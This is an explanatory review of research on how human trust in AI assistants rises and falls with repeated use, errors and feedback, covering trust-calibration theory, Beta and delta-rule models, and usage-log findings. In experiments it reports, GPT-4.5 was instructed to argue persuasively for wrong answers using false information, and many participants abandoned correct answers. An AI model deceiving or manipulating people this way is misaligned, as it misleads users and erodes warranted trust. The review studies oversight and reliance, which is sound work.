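# How human trust in an AI assistant changes over repeated use and after errors

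## Trust, reliance and how researchers track them over time

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, is a computer program that answers questions or carries out tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people's responses to a chatbot over repeated sessions, reports that about a quarter of surveyed adults in the United States and more than half of those in the United Kingdom say they use AI daily. People who use the same assistant hundreds of times carry over an impression of how dependable it is, and that impression affects how closely they look at the next answer.

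Psychologists and engineers have studied how pilots and plant operators come to trust automatic controllers since at least the 1980s. Much later work still takes its vocabulary from a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*. The review opens with accidents such as the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

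### Trust, reliance and checking

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust requires both conditions, so a person who has nothing to lose if the assistant's answer is wrong has no need to trust it.

Reliance is the behaviour of following an assistant's output or letting it act. To connect trust to reliance, Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

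Checking is any effort to find out whether an output or action is right before accepting it, such as opening a cited source or running code.

Trust in an AI assistant, reliance on it and checking of its answers don't always change together. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science about where they go for help. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." With an assignment due at nine, such a student might copy the answer without checking it, relying on the AI completely despite low trust. With a free afternoon, the same student might test every line without trusting the AI any more. The interviews also showed the opposite pattern, in which students trusted their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent.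 Eight interviews cannot establish how common either pattern is, but they show that a measure of trust is a poor substitute for a measure of reliance.

*PaperTrail* (2026) supports this with an experiment on an interface that sets the claims in an AI-written answer beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model (the kind of text-generating system behind modern chatbots) with this interface than with an ordinary one, a medium-sized difference, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in reliance, but the fall in trust clearly did not carry over into behaviour in any simple way.

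### Calibration and overreliance

Trust should match what the system can actually do, so more trust is not better in itself. Lee and See call this match calibration. On a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis, good calibration lies on the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to misuse the system, and the area below it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

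The resolution and specificity of trust also matter when someone uses an assistant repeatedly. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user who trusts an assistant that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or moments. A user with high functional specificity might trust an assistant with grammar but doubt its citations. High temporal specificity means that trust changes as capability changes, which is hard to achieve when a software update can alter an assistant overnight.

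The corresponding failures in behaviour are overreliance and underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) count any acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance and any rejection of correct advice as underreliance. For studying checking, it is more useful to define overreliance narrowly, as accepting a wrong output that a check could have caught. If no available check would have exposed the error, closer attention would not have helped.

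A user whose trust is well calibrated on average can still overrely on an assistant. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and the user believes exactly that, so their trust is perfectly calibrated. If they accept every answer, 90% of their decisions will be right, quite possibly more than they would manage alone, but they will also accept every error. Whether this is foolish depends on how much harm an error does and how long checking an answer takes. The user would benefit from being able to tell which answers are wrong, but their overall level of trust doesn't help them do this.

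### Why one rating is not enough

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, observe that most earlier studies measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which they call the snapshot view. A snapshot doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling. For example, two users might both rate their trust at 60 out of 100 after a month. The first started at 90 and has been losing confidence since the assistant invented a reference, while the second started at 30 and has been pleasantly surprised. Their ratings are the same, but next month the first may well check the assistant's answers more and the second less.

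Trust dynamics refers to how trust changes from one interaction to the next. Experiments with automation have found that trust tends to shift after each experience, to change more after failures than after successes, and to settle with repeated use of the same system.

Average trust scores, like one-time measurements, can hide changes in individuals' trust. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, and again after a 10-day project in which they used the tool on a large body of existing code. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, but the change was not statistically significant. Yet after the project, 39.4% of the students said their trust had increased and 36.6% said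 it had decreased. Of those who had gained trust during the lecture, 40% reported losing some during the project. These percentages rely on the students' recollections, which may be unreliable.

### Three kinds of study

**Many trials in one session.** Yang and colleagues' own experiment is a clear example. Seventy-five people studied 150 pictures and then went through 40 trials, each time picking out the picture they had seen before from a pair. They answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. Then they marked their trust on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Subtracting each rating from the next gave 39 adjustments per person:

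trust adjustment on trial *i* = trust after trial *i* − trust after trial *i* − 1

With this design, researchers can link a change in trust to the success or failure just before it, but they learn much less about trust in daily life. Participants could earn a bonus of one to five dollars, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that chatbot users seldom get. Experiments on AI advice are also somewhat artificial. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system.

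Some studies hold repeated sessions over days or weeks, which gives people time to forget or to compare notes with colleagues. A thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, alongside shorter laboratory studies and interviews with logistics professionals. Such designs can detect gradual change. In *Tailored to you*, participants in every condition found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the sessions went on. It is uncertain how long these studies need to last, but *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that nonlinear patterns need at least four weeks to emerge.

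More participants drop out the longer a study runs, and they may not do so at random. If people who encounter a bad error are the most likely to quit, average trust among those who remain will rise even if nobody has become more trusting. Participants also know they are being observed, which may change how they behave.

**Usage logs.** Companies and researchers can use logs to examine what very large numbers of people do in their own work. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from collections of shared or donated chats. When the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed it. That figure covers only checking done through the chat, because the logs don't include clicks on sources or searches in other windows. When a user continues the conversation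 without questioning an answer, the logs may not show whether they verified it elsewhere or never read it.

Logs also contain less repeated use by the same people than their size suggests. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools, for instance by editing files and running commands. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

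Analysts can instead study the effect of experience by comparing new users with experienced ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. Growing trust is only one possible explanation, because experienced users are the ones who chose to stay, they may set different tasks, and the product improved over the period.

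### What the measures leave out

Ratings after each trial show changes in trust in the most detail, but they interrupt people to ask about something they might not otherwise have considered. The wording of a single question can also mislead. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of an AI tool for literature reviews, asked about trust in the output "without additional human checking". Participants may have taken this to mean checking beyond the steps the tool already required, so a high score did not show that they would skip verification.

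Longer questionnaires give steadier scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a validated 12-item scale of trust in automation and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. But intentions don't always match behavior. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some people who said they fully verified a language model's output had also accepted its summaries uncritically.

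Researchers who prefer behaviour often count how frequently people agree with the advice, or how frequently they switch to it after first answering differently. As Raees and Papangelis point out, neither count takes account of whether the advice was right. Agreement also includes the cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The usual remedy, which 20 of their 22 studies adopted, is to collect the person's own answer first. It is then possible to calculate two more informative rates:

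- Relative AI reliance: when the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, how often do they switch to it?
- Relative self-reliance: when the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, how often do they hold their ground?

However, the remedy of making people commit to an answer before they see the advice may itself make them think harder, and few chatbot users work that way.

Approval rates are similarly ambiguous. Claude Code shows an approval prompt before some actions, asking the user to allow or refuse them. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which treats the figure as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the same page says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a careful reader would approve most of those too.

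Time spent checking looks more promising and is easy to record. Pal and colleagues logged decision times as a sign of hesitation, but a long pause can mean careful verification, confusion or a break. People also get faster with practice, so a decline in checking time over several weeks is weak evidence of complacency (checking less than the risk warrants because the system has usually been right).

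Researchers come closest to measuring overreliance directly when they plant errors. The experimenter includes an output or action known to be wrong and sees whether the person stops it. Pal and colleagues did something similar in their interviews, asking students to compare explanations, some of which contained deliberate mistakes. With an agent, an experimenter could include a request to run a harmful command among the routine approval prompts. However, this method yields very few observations per person, because anyone who catches one planted error is likely to start looking for more. People may also have less to lose in an experiment than when working on their own files.

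### How long researchers have followed users

Few studies have followed the same users of language models for long. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for studying people's interactions with AI over time and finds that controlled studies typically last weeks. Its examples range from three to 12 weeks. Most concern loneliness, intimacy or emotional dependence, and they provide little evidence about whether people check what an assistant tells them. Longer records of ordinary use exist, but chatbot companies keep most of them private. Some researchers instead use language models to simulate users, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that these simulations become unrealistic over long periods.

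Long studies of reliance are also scarce. Raees and Papangelis describe its development over time as under-explored, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance and calibration immediately after people use a system. The exceptions it lists include repeated legal decisions, chess players' use of AI feedback and the field study of logistics professionals. Such research is even scarcer for human-like robots and virtual characters. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) found only two studies of change over time, one of them a single 20-minute interaction.

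As a result, researchers have to piece together evidence about months of use from short experiments and usage logs. Experiments can identify what makes trust rise or fall, and logs can show how large numbers of people behave, but hardly anyone has used both methods with the same group of users. Even a year-long study would be hard to interpret, because the assistant would probably change several times before the study ended, and a user's trust might rise simply because they noticed that it had improved. Early research on plant controllers mostly avoided this problem.

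## How each success and failure changes trust

In the best known of those early experiments, published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurization plant. After every trial, they asked people how much they trusted the plant's automation. Later experiments on trust dynamics have borrowed this method.

### A pump that failed twice

Participants ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Yang and colleagues write that each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapted the results for fighter pilots, gives four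 average fault sizes, from 15% to 35%. With a 20% fault, a pump set to 50 might deliver 40 or 60.

Trust rose mildly while the pumps worked, fell a long way after each fault, and then climbed back. Lee and Moray looked for an equation that would reproduce the ratings. In Raeth and Reising's restatement, with the products multiplied out, it reads:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × current fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × current performance − 0.013 × previous performance

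Trust is measured on a scale from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do. Fault size is coded from 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest), with 0 for no fault. "Previous" means one trial earlier.

If the plant runs steadily at 80% of its best with no faults, the equation settles at a trust of about 9.1. If the largest fault then occurs for a single trial and performance drops to 60%, trust falls to 4.9. Trust recovers most of this loss on the next trial, when the pump works again, rising to 8.2. It then rises more slowly, to 8.6 and 8.8 over the following two trials. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis reporting four experiments on a simulated plant of this kind, also found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

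The equation goes back only one trial, and Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Earlier trials still affect trust through the previous rating, but only 57% of that rating carries over each time, so less than 1% of a trial's effect is left ten trials later. The equation also has no term for the length of a track record, so a fault lowers trust by the same amount on trial 26 as on trial 2,600.

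### Three regularities

Experiments with automation keep finding that trust depends on its previous value, that failures affect it more than successes do, and that it settles with repeated use. Yang and colleagues call these tendencies continuity, negativity bias, and stabilization.

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults in 50 trials, so the large drops in trust might have reflected how rare the faults were. Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment had many more failures, up to 12 in 40 trials, and the bias remained. Participants answered once alone and once after seeing the aid's recommendation, so the results also show how a person's own performance affects how they judge the aid's.

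| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Correct advice raised trust more when the person had been wrong alone (+1.9) than when they already had the answer (+1.2). Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person gave up a right answer to follow it (−5.0) than when they ignored it (−3.7). Yang and colleagues call the second pattern outcome bias and find it disconcerting, since the aid made the same mistake in both cases. If the pattern holds for AI assistants, an invented reference that a user catches before sending a document would lower their trust less than one a colleague finds afterwards. A user who checks carefully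 may therefore stay fairly trusting of an assistant that often makes mistakes.

The amount that trust changed after each success or failure did not differ significantly between the groups whose aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, but their final trust did, at 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 points respectively. Yang and colleagues conclude that people end up trusting a less reliable aid less mainly because it fails more often.

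When an aid is usually right, a failure is rarer than a success and therefore more informative, so even an unbiased person's trust should fall more after a failure than it rises after a success. If an aid is right 80% of the time, successes come four times as often as failures, so each failure has to move the person's estimate four times as far as each success to keep it near 80%. The larger drop alone is therefore not evidence that people judge machines harshly. To find out whether people also give failures extra weight, researchers need a model that separates the weight of an event from the surprise it causes.

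### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built such a model. It keeps two running totals for each person: α (alpha), the evidence in favour of the machine, and β (beta), the evidence against it. Trust after each trial follows a Beta distribution with these two parameters, a standard probability curve for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The model's prediction is the average of that curve:

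expected trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds the person's success weight to α, and each failure adds their failure weight to β. Four numbers describe a person: the starting values of α and β and the two weights. The starting values determine both how trusting someone is at first and how firmly they hold that view. For example, a person who starts at α = 6 and β = 4 and another who starts at α = 60 and β = 40 both have a trust of 0.60. One failure with a weight of 3 lowers the first person's trust to 0.46 but the second person's only to 0.58.

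Take the first person, with a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3.

| Point in time | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After ten successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |
| After twelve more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

In this example, one failure erases half the trust gained from ten successes, and regaining it takes twelve more successes. In general, the number of successes needed to cancel a failure is α/β just before the failure, multiplied by the failure weight and divided by the success weight, which here is 4 × 3 ÷ 1 = 12.

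If the same person had seen 100 successes from the start, α would be 106 and trust 0.96, and a failure would lower trust only to 0.94. But α/β before the failure would be 26.5, so trust would take 80 successes to return to its old level. In this model, a failure after a long record of success lowers trust less, but recovery takes more successes.

All three regularities follow from these rules. Trust is continuous because each total starts from its previous value. The model separates the bias into two parts, the surprise of a failure when trust is high and any extra weight people give to failures. At a trust of 0.80, with both weights equal to 1, surprise alone makes a failure move trust four times as far as a success. Raising the failure weight to 3 increases the ratio to about eleven. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to people's ratings, the failure weight was generally larger than the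 success weight, so most participants seemed to give failures more weight than surprise alone would explain. At very low trust, a success moves trust further than a failure, even with the failure weight at 3. With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, a success adds 0.08 and a failure takes away only 0.02.

Stabilization comes from the growth of the totals, since each new event is a smaller share of the evidence. If the machine's reliability stays constant at *r*, trust approaches a fixed level:

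long-run trust = (*r* × success weight) / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at *r*, which would be perfect calibration. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, however long the person uses it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust ratings also finished below the aid's true reliability in all three groups. However, participants gave these ratings by marking a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which is not the same as estimating a percentage, and 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle.

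Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on 39 people who had each steered four simulated drones with a joystick while watching for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector, right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, raised alerts, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers started from the patterns of the other 38, added that person's first ten ratings, and then gave the model one more rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for a more recent model. The comparison slightly favours the Beta model, because Guo and Yang removed information about people's behaviour from the other two so that all three used only the machine's record. When the Beta model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

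### People the model does not fit

The model predicted some participants' ratings much better than others'. Guo and Yang used a clustering algorithm to sort participants into three types, based on how badly the model predicted their ratings and how low those ratings were overall. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust roughly as the model predicts and then settled. Oscillators' trust rose and fell throughout. Disbelievers kept their trust very low whatever the detector did; four of the 39 participants almost always gave ratings near the bottom of the scale.

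The name "Bayesian" fits the largest type only loosely, because a textbook Bayesian would count successes and failures equally and most of these people did not. The oscillator type is also partly a product of the method. Prediction error was one of the two features, so an oscillator is to some extent just a person whom the model fails to predict, and the label does not explain why. That person might be responding sensibly to things the model leaves out, such as whether the detector missed a threat or raised a false alarm, or how busy they were with the joystick.

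Yang's group later looked for the same types among 130 people, who completed 100 trials with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector's recommendations blindly, and the types also differed in their performance and in how they rated the experience afterwards. The researchers could predict a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. That may be good enough to flag someone who could need different training, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much oversight to expect from a particular person.

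Disbelief may have been reasonable in that experiment. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis which estimated that automation starts to help at about 70% reliability and found that less reliable aids can make people perform worse. A participant who ignored a detector that was right 62% of the time, and looked at the images instead, may have had the best-calibrated trust of anyone in the experiment. Doing the same with an assistant that is right 98% of the time would waste a lot of effort, though it would also catch some errors that other people miss.

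### A first failure after a long run of success

For people who use an assistant every day, the model's most important prediction is that a failure barely affects trust after 100 successes. The data behind the model cannot confirm this, because nearly all of Guo and Yang's participants saw failures early on. A detector that errs at random 10% of the time has only about a 7% chance of completing its first 25 trials without a mistake, and almost no chance of completing 100. The participants' ratings show that failures reduce trust less as people gain experience with a machine they already know to be imperfect, but this may not hold for someone who has never seen the machine fail.

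The pump experiment comes closer, because its first fault occurred on trial 26, and trust fell sharply. Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in which participants had 20 good experiences with an automated system and one or two failures, and trust dropped steeply after the failures. For the person in the worked example, the Beta model would predict that a failure after 25 successes lowers trust by only 0.07, from 0.89 to 0.82.

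A larger failure weight would deepen the fall in trust but slow the recovery in proportion. Lowering this person's trust to 0.66 would require a failure weight of 12, and they would then need 93 more successes to regain their earlier level of trust. Lee and Moray's participants had only 13 trials between faults, and their trust recovered soon after a fault. The Beta model with fixed weights cannot easily produce both a steep drop and a quick recovery in the same person, but Lee and Moray's older equation can.

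The main alternative comes from research on how people learn probabilities. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* discusses the "delta rule", under which people adjust their estimate after every experience in proportion to how wrong it was:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The trust estimate is an average of past outcomes, scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, in which recent outcomes count most and old successes gradually drop out. With a learning rate of 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.96 to 0.86, whether it follows 100 successes or 10,000, and the estimate takes 12 successes to recover. In the Beta model, an estimate that starts at almost the same value falls by about 0.03 and takes 80 successes to recover.

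The better rule depends on whether the machine might have changed. If its reliability is fixed, every past success is equally good evidence, and one failure in a hundred should barely lower a person's trust. But a pump that has worked 25 times and then delivers a third too much may have broken, in which case its earlier record is weak evidence about the next trial. An AI assistant can also change after an update, so an experienced user who reacts strongly to a sudden failure isn't necessarily irrational.

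Neither rule explains every result. Under the Beta model, two people who see the same numbers of successes and failures end up with the same trust, whatever the order. Under the delta rule, the most recent events should matter most. In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange with the help of automated recommendations, over 300 trials. For one group the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100%, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%, so both saw the same total number of errors. Trust fell in the declining group, as either rule would predict. But it also fell in the improving group, even though that aid made no errors in the last 50 trials. Trust rose in a further group, whose aid improved from 70% to 100%.

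The effect of a bad start therefore seems to last longer than the delta rule predicts. The experiment is an imperfect test, because nobody told the participants whether the aid had been right, and some may never have noticed that it was improving. Alternatively, people may not adjust their trust smoothly. In some experiments on probability learning, people held an estimate steady and then shifted it in a jump. More recent work suggests that those jumps may be an artefact of experiments in which changing an estimate took more effort than leaving it alone.

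Current evidence suggests that failures reduce trust much less once a user has come to expect them. A first failure after a clean record probably reduces trust far more than the Beta model predicts, but the direct evidence comes from runs of 20 to 25 successes. These experiments don't show what happens after several thousand.

### From detectors to open-ended assistants

The main assumptions of Guo and Yang's model are that the machine's ability is constant, each outcome is either a success or a failure, and the person learns the outcome as soon as the task ends. Their participants had all 100 interactions within about an hour. A drone's threat detector in a laboratory meets these conditions, but a chatbot meets hardly any of them.

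The assumption that feedback is prompt matters most. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment. The person learns only on arriving at the surgery that the doctor has moved it, so the feedback is late, but the error is still discovered. When an assistant gives a wrong date for a historical event, the user may never find out, and their trust then changes as if the answer had been right. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and the user notices one error in four, they experience it as 95% reliable. With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, their trust heads towards 0.86, whereas the trust of someone who noticed every error would settle at 0.57. Both users update their trust by the same rule, so the gap comes entirely from which errors they notice. The next section covers how people learn when they get no feedback.

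The outcomes from the pumps and detectors were also easy to score. But an assistant's answer to a legal question may contain nine sound paragraphs and one misread statute, and two users could reasonably disagree about whether it failed. Lee and Moray's equation includes the size of a fault, but the Beta model does not. Guo and Yang suggest that future work grade performance on several levels, but somebody would then have to decide how bad each kind of error is.

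Raeth and Reising faced this difficulty when they adapted Lee and Moray's equation for combat aircraft. The largest fault in the original data was 35%, coded as 4, but a combat aircraft's decision aid can fail completely. They coded total failure as 5, only one step above a 35% fault. Lee recommended using 5 for a 45% fault instead, as a more likely extrapolation of the original data. Raeth and Reising kept their coding and acknowledged that no experimental data supported it. They also made the equation take more of the past into account and added a measure of danger, because they expected experienced pilots to take a longer view. Estimating how much trust an AI assistant loses by inventing a citation, as opposed to writing a clumsy sentence, requires similar guesswork.

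Treating trust as a single level is another simplification. Experiments with simulated industrial plants have found that distrust of one function spreads to other functions of the same component but not to independent components. It isn't clear what counts as a component in a language model. A user who catches an arithmetic slip might doubt only the assistant's arithmetic, everything it produces, or AI systems in general. The Beta model could be extended to keep a separate pair of totals for each kind of task, but each pair would rest on much less evidence, so the trust estimates would take longer to settle.

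Trust may not settle over longer periods. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee consider teams on long missions, such as deep space exploration, whose members affect one another's trust in automation. They point out that the studies behind the assumption that trust converges typically last only hours or days. They suggest that over long missions trust may instead be contingent, meaning that small early disturbances lead people to different end points. Coworkers in an office can also affect one another's trust, for example when one person's story about a ruined spreadsheet circulates for months.

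In the detector experiments, everyone saw the same evidence regardless of how much they trusted the machine. Outside the laboratory, trust affects what people see. In the last experiment of his thesis, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. A distrustful user who checks closely will find more of an assistant's mistakes, which gives them further reason for distrust. A trusting user checks less, notices fewer mistakes and counts the ones they miss as successes. Two people could therefore start with slightly different impressions of the same assistant, update their trust by the same rule after every answer, and still differ more in their trust over time.

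## What users learn about a language model with and without feedback

A failed test or a colleague's objection can reveal an assistant's errors that a user missed, but in everyday use such feedback often comes late or never. A mistake in code written by an agent may go unnoticed for months. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice and never learns how the applicant would have done. People also tend to ask assistants about things they don't already know, which makes wrong answers harder for them to notice.

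In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to find out how much feedback matters when people hold real conversations with a language model. They registered their hypotheses before analysing the data.

### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to say whether the Earth, if shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. The questions were hard, and the students got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

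Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. The advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed it to give false information. Depending on the student's group, the assigned answer was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer. A second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody saw the correct answers.

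The clearest evidence of reliance comes from conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the student's first answer, because the student had to give up that answer to follow the assistant. The table shows how often students switched to the assistant's answer.

| Assistant's record | First conversation, with feedback | Fourth conversation, with feedback | Fifth conversation, with feedback | Fifth conversation, no feedback |
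|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 56% | 35% | 61% | 89% |

The gap in the first conversation probably arose because students resisted false arguments somewhat better than true ones. It can't reflect trust in a track record, because the assistant didn't have one yet. As students learned from feedback over the next three conversations, they relied more on the assistant that was always right, and their reliance on the other two fell by about 20 points.

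The fifth conversation is not comparable with the fourth because it used a question on which the student had felt very unsure. It still allows a fair comparison between groups, because the assistant always disagreed and was right for about half of the students in each. The assistant's record made a large difference to how much students relied on it when they received feedback, and no difference when they did not. Students without feedback also showed no systematic change in reliance over the five conversations.

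Even with feedback, students did not fully adjust. After watching the assistant fail all four times, 61% still switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance from their low confidence alone. The same students rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. They also could not tell why it had failed, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

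### Giving up a right answer

The third experiment tested whether these results depended on weakly held opinions. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong option, so switching answers was always a mistake. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

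| Format and earlier record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, never right | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, never right | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the assistant with the good record about three times as often as the one with the bad record. Without feedback, they followed the assistant that had always been wrong slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

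The 67% suggests that feedback carries a risk as well as helping students learn. Those students had seen the assistant get four questions right, including two that they had confidently got wrong, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer after talking with it. Only 38% of the students without feedback did so. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each group had only about 50 people, but the difference is plausible. Feedback had taught the students that the assistant was more reliable than they were, which was true until the fifth conversation. Feedback can only show people how accurate the assistant has been so far, so it cannot warn them about a first error.

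Students who got no feedback could still spot some bad arguments. In their first four conversations, they ended up with the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. But rejecting a false argument did not make them warier of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

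### Trust in language models starts high

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and that their reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected people to begin cautiously and defer more as they saw it perform well. In terms of the Beta model, these users start with much more evidence for the assistant (α) than against it (β), and β hardly grows without feedback.

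The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers. American adults with an average age of 37 each discussed five questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. People ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to the model's answer and 50% to the human's. A good record also mattered far more for the model. In the last conversation, 90% switched if the model had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

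This is not a clean test of whether people prefer advice from machines, because the human advisers had to defend assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about. About half the time, they had chosen the other answer themselves. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the model's. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly.

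The claim that trust is "lost rather than gained" also needs qualifying, because a good record probably does add something to an already high start. Reliance on the always-right model rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant change, but growth was harder to detect because the model argued for the truth in most of the first conversations and in only half of the last ones. When the researchers compared conversations in which the truth was equally likely to be on the model's side, reliance rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, and a variant of it gave a weaker result.

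Other evidence also suggests that trust starts high. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read a model's ordinary explanations of its answers and judged how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the model's accuracy.

### How far the results reach

Assistants are rarely instructed to defend a falsehood, as GPT-4.5 was here. Most errors users encounter are inadvertent, and an ordinary chatbot might hedge or back down when challenged. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its assigned answer, and persuasion then nearly always failed. Five short conversations in one sitting are also weak evidence about people who have used an assistant for a year. The first three experiments sampled students at a single American university, and the fourth, with older adults, had no group without feedback.

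The researchers told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. The experiments therefore measure how much people rely on the model when they can check its answers only with their own reasoning. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right. People with a search engine and something at stake might have caught more of the false answers.

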